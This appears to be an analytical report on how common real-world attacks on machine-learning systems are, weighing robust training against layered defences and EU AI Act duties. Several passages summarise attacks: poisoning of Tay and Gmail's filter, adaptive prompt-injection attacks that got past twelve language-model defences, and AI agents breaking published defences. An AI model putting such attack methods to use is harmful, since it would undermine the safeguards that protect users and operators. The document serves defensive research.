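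Even the five are doubtful. Two reported image recognition errors in autonomous vehicles but were not sure that anyone had caused them on purpose. One described job applicants who flooded a system to work out the best strategy, and another wrote vaguely of retrained systems giving false outputs. In the clearest case, workers who labelled training data at a partner company felt threatened by automation and either delayed the labelling or sabotaged it. This was poisoning by insiders, done without an algorithm.

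Accidents can look much like attacks. One respondent described a model that got worse because a badly configured filter had left its training data with too much of one family of malware.

The respondents may have known more than most practitioners, because the researchers recruited partly through their own contacts and through online groups, including one for a toolkit that defends models against attacks. Many practitioners would not recognise an attack. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews by Boenisch and colleagues in which 24% of practitioners had not heard of any of the common types. The paper also states that attacks are significantly more frequent than many practitioners realise.

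Newer surveys have similar weaknesses. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) asked respondents whether they had encountered a "security issue related to Machine learning", which could cover a stolen database as well as a poisoned model. *SoK* (2024) asked 106 American healthcare professionals to describe AI security incidents they had experienced, but they could report only incidents that somebody had noticed.

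### What the incident records contain

MITRE listed 33 case studies in ATLAS in September 2025. Cunningham and Dotter report that a project with 16 companies, which ended with the April 2026 updates, contributed more than 20 new ones. EC-Council, which certifies security professionals, puts the total at 57.

EC-Council describes all 57 cases in ATLAS as "real-world", but not all of them were malicious. The Chinese tax fraud was, but the Proofpoint case was a test by researchers. MITRE's maturity labels do not separate the two kinds, because they apply to techniques rather than individual cases. So there is no reliable published figure for how many of the 57 were malicious.

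Raff and colleagues analysed eight cases, most of them from ATLAS. Only two involved someone accused of exploiting an unwilling victim for gain. One was the tax fraud, and the other was Google's accusation in 2011 that Microsoft's search engine Bing was copying its results, which Microsoft denied. The other six were academic experiments or weaknesses that outsiders had found and disclosed. Eight selected cases cannot establish a proportion for the whole catalogue, but they show why the number of cases in it is a poor measure of crime.

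Some malicious attacks on AI target the systems that host a model rather than the model itself. *MITRE ATLAS* (Liaghati, 2025) includes such attacks among recent malicious examples. A rise in the number of "AI attacks" may therefore partly reflect ordinary hacking of a new kind of target.

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm involving AI, is larger but even less suited to counting attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues searched it in August 2022, when it held more than 1,600 reports, and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". By March 2026 it held 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026).

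Many of these incidents had no attacker. In one, a car killed a pedestrian, and in another, face recognition led to a wrongful arrest. Contributors can record whether someone intended harm, but often leave such fields empty. Keyword searches also miss cases, because a journalist writing about a benefit fraudster in a wig has no reason to use the phrase "adversarial machine learning".

Krawczyk and colleagues repeat a larger count of 500 attacks, from a dataset named after ATLAS. This is almost nine times the number of case studies that EC-Council gives for ATLAS, so it cannot be a count of those cases.

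### Unreported attacks and memorable demonstrations

*Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024) compares nine collections of AI incidents, with counts updated to July 2026. Most rely on news articles and other public sources instead of reports from the victims. The only one with anonymous reports has 32 entries. A bank that discovers a weakness in its face check has little reason to tell a journalist, since this could alarm customers and help criminals.

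Public records also probably over-represent striking demonstrations and under-represent routine fraud, because striking demonstrations attract more attention. Researchers need new results to publish, and a car that steers into the wrong lane makes a better conference talk than a blurred logo. The Next Web's *An AI hacking trick is now being used to split the word* described the spammers' use of invisible characters in 2026 as "something duller" than hiding instructions for AI models.

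Victims may also fail to notice the attacks that work best, which is a good reason to doubt low estimates. But the unnoticed attacks did not necessarily use gradients. They could just as easily have used blurred logos or stolen accounts, as some known attacks did.

### Is poisoning unrealistic?

Raff and colleagues classify poisoning as "unrealistic" for the average company when the attacker lacks full knowledge of the model. They argue that an attacker would often have to alter a lot of data, that careful tests have found that poisoning often fails, and that a company can return to an earlier version of its data. They looked for real examples of such attacks and found none.

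But Raff and colleagues excluded ATLAS cases in which the attackers didn't use an algorithm. One was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from conversations on Twitter in 2016 until users taught it to write racist messages. They themselves describe this as poisoning. Leaving Tay out makes sense for judging whether companies need protection against attacks that use machine learning, but not for measuring how often people poison models, because the attackers in Gmail's case also needed only accounts and false reports.

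Google's experience seems to contradict this directly, since spammers repeatedly tried to poison Gmail's filter. It is not known whether they succeeded. Bursztein (2018) calls such attempts to shift the line between good and bad inputs the most common type of attack Google observed, apparently meaning the most common type of poisoning.

Both views can be right if they concern different companies. Anyone with a Gmail account can contribute to the data Gmail's filter learns from, but outsiders can't do the same for a factory that predicts machine failures from its own sensors. Grosse and colleagues' survey results fit this explanation. Respondents who dismissed poisoning most often said that outsiders could not access their data, while those who took it seriously most often said that it mattered in their particular application.

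Raff and colleagues' rating is therefore reasonable for a company that controls its training data, but not for one that trains its models on data from the public. Even a company that controls its data has to trust the people who label it.

### How much did spammers borrow from AI research?

The spammers who used invisible characters in 2026 do not seem to have taken the method from AI security research. Microsoft (2026) found their campaign while looking for hidden instructions to language models, but the spammers had used the characters only to split words. Microsoft (2021) had already described phishing campaigns that did this with other invisible characters.

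At most, the spammers took a new set of characters from the research and used it for an old trick. They may have found the characters on their own. The case is still a warning that criminals can quickly pick up a published idea if it takes only a few lines of code, even if they don't use it for the purpose the researchers had in mind.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A security company could examine a random sample of the pages its detector accepted, as well as the uncertain ones. If one accepted page in 10,000 contained a calculated alteration, the company would need to check about 30,000 pages to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. Analysts could not check the pages by eye, because they might miss faint noise.

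For each suspicious page, the company could restore the original logo and make random changes of the same size. If the random changes fooled the detector about as often as the phisher's version, there would be no reason to suspect that anyone had calculated the phisher's changes. If only the phisher's exact pattern worked, someone had probably searched for it. The company still could not tell from this test whether the search used a gradient or trial and error.

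Seized computers are better evidence of the methods attackers use. Michael Smith's emails showed how he spread his fake plays, and a phisher's computer might contain the program that altered the logos. But police get this evidence only from the attackers they catch, who may be less skilled than the others.

Standard reports from victims would help show how often attacks happen. Bieringer and colleagues have designed a form that records an incident separately from the weakness behind it, and the European standards body ETSI has chosen it as the basis for a standard. But their definition of an incident requires actual harm, so attempts that a filter blocked would not count. Companies would also have to report a sample of blocked attacks to show what attackers try, not only what succeeds.

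### Does cheap AI help change the methods?

Krawczyk and colleagues write that criminals now use AI to automate malware production and write phishing messages that imitate official ones, and that people without technical skills may be able to carry out complex attacks. The cases described earlier fit this account. Smith used generated songs to spread his fake plays, others used face-swapping software instead of a wig and a forged photo, and others used programs to write reviews by invented customers. In each case AI made the fake material easier to produce, but the fraud stayed much the same.

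AI could change more than that by doing the skilled work that attacks require. Berlin considered engineering the expensive part of an attack, and the contest winners needed expert knowledge of web pages. Language models can now supply much of both. In a laboratory demonstration by Caville and colleagues, a language model improved promotional text by trial and error, without a gradient or access to a model's internals.

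A phisher could use the same trial and error on logos and page layouts. This method takes far less mathematical skill than a gradient-based attack, so criminals are more likely to adopt it. None of the confirmed incidents above shows them using it against a detector. They would still need feedback, and a program that can write a new version of a page in seconds helps little if the phisher has to wait hours to learn whether the last one got through.

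## When is a more robust model worth its cost?

Robust training is the main defence against the calculated alterations to inputs that are common in research papers. It makes a model more expensive to train and usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. As far as anyone knows, criminals have so far carried out their attacks without such alterations, so a company has to ask whether the protection justifies the expense and the likely loss of accuracy, or whether changing other parts of the system would protect it better.

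### Training on attacks

In ordinary training, a program shows the model an image, measures the error and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce it. In robust training, the program attacks the image first. It looks for the alteration, within a fixed limit, that increases the model's error most, and then adjusts the model to give the right answer for the altered image. In symbols, it looks for the model θ that makes the average of

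max error(θ, *x* + δ, *y*), where no pixel changes by more than ε,

as small as possible. Here *x* is a training image, *y* is its correct label and δ is the alteration.

Each attack step takes about as much computing as an ordinary training step, so training with ten-step attacks takes about 11 times as much computing as ordinary training. *Generalist++* (2025) reports that this has limited the use of robust training on large collections of images. For ImageNet, which holds over a million photographs, the researchers used three attack steps instead of ten, which saves computing but means the model learns from weaker attacks. Raff and colleagues put the total at 100 to more than 1,000 times the computing of ordinary training, and a company has to repeat that computing whenever it retrains.

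Robust training lowers accuracy for a different reason. An ordinary model uses many weak clues, such as a faint texture that tends to appear in pictures of cats. Such a clue helps on ordinary images, but an attacker can add the texture to a picture of a dog. Robust training teaches the model to ignore the clue, so it makes more mistakes on images where the clue would have helped.

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measured this loss for 186 robust models. The table shows the most robust model for each of three image collections. The attacks could change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range, or 1.6% for ImageNet.

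| Images | Best ordinary model | Most robust model, ordinary images | Most robust model, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 99.5% | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 96.1% | 75.1% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet (1,000 classes) | 91.0% | 78.8% | 62.1% |

The first two columns overstate the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a better design. Bunzel compared robust ImageNet models with ordinary ones of the same design and found an average loss of 8.5 points. Results ranged from a loss of 20.5 points to a gain of 0.4. However, the ordinary models were trained with older recipes. The newest robust models in the comparison date from 2024, so later ones may do better.

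### Defences against attackers who adapt

Many defences performed much better in their inventors' tests than in later ones. Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, count more than thirty published defences against adversarial examples that later research showed to be ineffective. Besides robust training, the common approaches are to add a second model that detects altered images, or to clean each image before it reaches the main model. An attacker who knows about the detector can search for an alteration that fools both models.

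This work is becoming easier to automate. In the same study, AI agents broke 37% of the defences when working with the researchers' own code, and 87% of those that teachers had rewritten as exercises. Language models have improved a lot since then, so 37% is probably too low for late 2026.

Defences for language models have the same weakness. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past 12 of them, most with a success rate above 90%, although the original tests of the majority had found rates near zero. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) found that some of the defences that did best against fixed attacks let through up to 50% of attacks that adapted to them, partly because models trained on examples of attacks remained vulnerable to strategies missing from those examples.

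As the table shows, robust training keeps part of its benefit under strong attacks, but only while the attacker stays within the limit on how much each pixel can change. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) examined machine learning systems with millions of users and concluded that most relevant attackers either cannot make such small changes or have no reason to keep to them. A phisher who blurs a logo, for example, changes many pixels by far more than 3%.

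### The break-even rule

Raff and colleagues compare the expected cost of errors with and without a robust model. Suppose the ordinary model is right on a share *A* of ordinary inputs, and a share *p* of all inputs are attacks. An ordinary error costs *c*ₙ and a successful attack costs *c*ₐ. If every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, its cost per input is

*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A*) + *c*ₐ*p*.

The robust model's accuracy is lower by *z*. Raff and colleagues assume that it makes errors on attacks no more often than on ordinary inputs, so its cost per input is

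*c*ₙ(1 − *p*)(1 − *A* + *z*) + *c*ₐ*p*(1 − *A* + *z*).

Setting the two costs equal and cancelling what they have in common gives

*c*ₐ*p*(*A* − *z*) = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*.

The left side is the damage from attacks that the robust model prevents, and the right side is the cost of its additional ordinary errors. The largest acceptable loss of accuracy is therefore

*z* = *c*ₐ*pA* / (*c*ₙ(1 − *p*) + *c*ₐ*p*).

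Suppose an ordinary model is 95% accurate and one in every 100 inputs is an attack. If a successful attack does as much harm as an ordinary error, the acceptable loss of accuracy is 0.01 × 0.95, or 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be at least 94.05% accurate. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm, the acceptable loss is 0.95 / 1.99, or about 48 points.

Such a large difference in cost is possible because a bank can often recover part of a loan it made in error, whereas a fraudster may already have moved the money abroad. With an accuracy loss of 8.5 points, the average for ImageNet models of the same design, a successful attack in this example would have to cost about ten times as much as an ordinary error for the more robust model to be worth using.

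Raff and colleagues then add the extra cost of training, *D*. The other terms are costs per input, so *D* has to be one too: the extra training bill divided by the number of inputs the model handles before its next retraining. If both kinds of error cost the same amount *c*, the robust model pays for itself when

*c* > *D* / (*pA* − *z*).

The paper's equation for this step contains a misprint. It subtracts the robust model's losses due to attacks, which would count them as savings, but the paper's result requires adding them.

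Suppose robust training costs an extra $100,000 and lowers accuracy by half a percentage point, and the model handles 10 million inputs before its next retraining. Then *D* is one cent and *pA* − *z* is 0.0045, so robust training pays only if an error costs more than $2.22. If accuracy falls by 0.95 points or more, robust training doesn't pay no matter how much an error costs, because it causes at least as many errors as it prevents.

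### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats the share of attacks as fixed, but attackers repeat what works. In 2026, for example, spammers' use of invisible characters grew about sixtyfold in one day. If *p* rises from 1% to 5%, the acceptable loss at equal costs rises from 0.95 to 4.75 points. A company that uses last month's share of attacks may therefore reject a robust model it will need next month. It would do better to estimate how many attacks it would receive if a working method became public.

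The assumption that a robust model handles attacks as well as ordinary inputs is too generous. The best ImageNet model got 78.8% of ordinary images right but only 62.1% of attacked ones. If a robust model gets a share *s* of attacked inputs right, the break-even condition becomes

*c*ₐ*ps* = *c*ₙ(1 − *p*)*z*.

If *s* is 62% and the loss is 8.5 points, a successful attack has to cost about 14 times as much as an ordinary error, rather than ten times, for the more robust model to be worth using.

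Raff and colleagues also assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, which favours robust training. Attackers who don't know the model in detail often fail. If only a third of their attempts succeed, the acceptable loss at equal costs falls from 0.95 to about 0.28 points. A company will seldom know any of these numbers precisely, so the rule is most useful for finding out which of them would change the decision.

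### Lowering the risk without a new model

Raff and colleagues argue that most companies should first make attacks rarer or less profitable. One way is to require a payment card or a security key before giving a prediction. A bank that recognises customers by voice can accept calls only from registered phones and ask each caller to repeat a random phrase. An attacker then needs the customer's phone as well as a way to fool the voice model. Such requirements burden honest people who have lost their phone or don't want to give their identity, and they achieve little where an attacker can buy accounts cheaply.

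Limiting queries and feedback makes it harder to refine an attack. Evtimov and colleagues' attacks seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even though they knew the code and models of the systems they examined. They suggest that a system should stop answering after several invalid or suspicious inputs. A stricter limit locks out more honest users, such as someone who keeps photographing a document in bad light. Frequent retraining can also make an attack stop working before the attacker has gained enough to justify the effort, though each retraining costs money and may introduce new mistakes.

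A company can sign each training item together with its label, as a hospital can sign test results and scans. An attacker then has to alter the item before anyone labels it, or get a job as a labeller. Having several people label each item makes one dishonest labeller less dangerous, but it multiplies the labelling wages. Signatures work better for a hospital's stored scans than for Gmail's "not spam" reports, because a false report is already false when Gmail receives it.

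Random audits let the company estimate *p* for the break-even rule. Faint noise does not stop reviewers from labelling an image correctly, so they can see that the model was wrong, though not always whether somebody caused the error. Auditors can also check how customers behave. Raff and colleagues give the example of a translation service customer who seems to live in France but requests translations between many pairs of languages that do not include French. This could be someone copying the model or an agency with foreign clients, so the company would have reason to ask about the requests but not to ban the customer.

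A person can also approve each update before it goes into use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay changed its behaviour without such approval, and a reviewer would probably have noticed the racist messages in a test conversation. Waiting for approval would have defeated the purpose of a chatbot that learns as it talks, but the delay matters much less for a model that a company updates monthly. Approval protects less well against poisoning aimed at a single future email, because the reviewer would have to think of testing that email.

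### Several layers instead of one model

Apruzzese and colleagues describe how Facebook combines such measures against spam in four layers.

- Automation: is a program carrying out the action? This layer also covers people who are only reading, and visitors who have not logged in.
- Access: did the user obtain permission to post legitimately? The account may be fake or hijacked, or somebody may have stolen an access token, a digital pass that lets an app act for a user.
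- Activity: does the account behave like an ordinary user's? Spammers differ in whom they contact, what mix of actions they take and how fast they act.
- Application: is the content itself forbidden? Deep learning models look for such things as nudity and hate speech, which genuine users also post.

A separate stage chooses the response, so a suspicious account, an unusual posting speed or a forbidden picture may all lead to the same CAPTCHA or ban. A spammer who rewrites the text and gets blocked again doesn't know whether the new wording was also bad or the wording never mattered. The layers also pass information to one another. If an account looks suspicious but not suspicious enough to block, Facebook can allow it fewer actions, so the spammer may hit a limit that other accounts don't have.

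Suppose each layer misses 20% of attacks. If the misses are independent, all four layers miss

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.0016,

or 0.16% of attacks. Replacing the content model with one that misses only 10% would halve this figure. Adding a fifth independent layer that misses 20% would reduce it to a fifth, which may well be cheaper than robust training.

In practice the misses are not independent, because layers often rely on the same signals. If a hijacked account has ten years of normal history, the access layer, the activity layer and the rule that sets its limits may all treat it as safe. Suppose 10% of attacks come from such accounts and each layer misses 80% of them, but only about 13% of the rest. Each layer still misses 20% of attacks overall, but about 4.1% get past all four, which is 26 times as many as if the misses were independent. A new layer is therefore most valuable when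 it uses evidence that the others do not.

More layers also block more honest users by mistake. If each of four layers independently blocks 0.5% of them, nearly 2% are blocked in total. The connections between layers can create weaknesses too. Evtimov and colleagues often found vulnerabilities in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. In some cases, one model failed to reject an invalid input, and the next processed something it had not been trained to handle.

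### When the model has to withstand the attack itself

Most of these measures do little when attackers have a copy of the model. An antivirus program runs on its customers' computers, so anyone can buy it and test files in private, without a query limit or an account check. Raff and colleagues therefore consider robust methods one of the few workable defenses against the attack on Cylance's antivirus product, in which researchers added harmless-looking text to malware. A published or stolen model is equally exposed.

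Raff and colleagues recommend using knowledge of the specific problem to make a model robust, which can give better protection for less money than general-purpose robust training. They cite earlier work, co-written by Raff, on malware detectors whose features can raise a file's danger score but never lower it. Adding harmless text to a file therefore can't make it look safer. However, these detectors have to ignore all evidence that a file is harmless, so they are likely to raise more false alarms.

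A model may also have to be robust because the system has no other signal to check it against. For example, a car whose only sensor is a camera may encounter a new stop sign that is missing from its map, and there is no time for a person to check. The developer should train the model on signs with the stickers, dirt and projected light that could appear on a road, since protection against tiny changes to every pixel would not necessarily help.

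Raff and colleagues add banks, governments and companies that supply models to many other businesses, because a successful attack on any of them could be worth a great deal. They advise other companies to include robustness in their long-term plans, because attacking the model may become an attacker's best remaining option as companies close the easier ways in.

### What official guidance and the law require

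In March 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the final version of its taxonomy of attacks as voluntary guidelines, meant mainly for people who design, develop, deploy, evaluate or govern AI systems. It lists defences against each type of attack and explains the limits of the common ones. Vassilev and colleagues decline to recommend an acceptable level of risk because it depends so much on the use. A company that follows the taxonomy still has to estimate how often attacks will happen and how much they will cost.

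Article 55 of the EU's AI Act imposes duties for general-purpose AI models that pose a systemic risk, and Article 15 does so for systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, such as some of those used in medicine. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and instructions that state how accurate they are. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to poisoning and adversarial examples. Systems that keep learning in use also need protection against feedback loops, in which a model's biased outputs influence its later inputs.

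Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires technical solutions that suit the circumstances and the risks. It allows for backup systems and doesn't mention robust training, so a provider could argue that several independent checks protect users better than a robust model with lower accuracy. It is uncertain how a regulator would judge this argument. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, by Nolte and colleagues, identifies shortcomings in the provisions and is meant to inform the technical standards and measurement methods that the Act still needs.

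Providers have more time to comply than the Act originally gave them. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that amendments now in force postpone the duties for many high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The date is 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems built into other products, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new schedule covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15.

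The article's main paragraph on attacks concerns "unauthorised third parties". This term clearly describes a stranger who puts a sticker on a road sign, but it is a poorer fit for a doctor or an insurer who has permission to enter data and enters something false. A provider that plans only for outsiders might therefore meet the wording of that paragraph without guarding against its most likely attacker.
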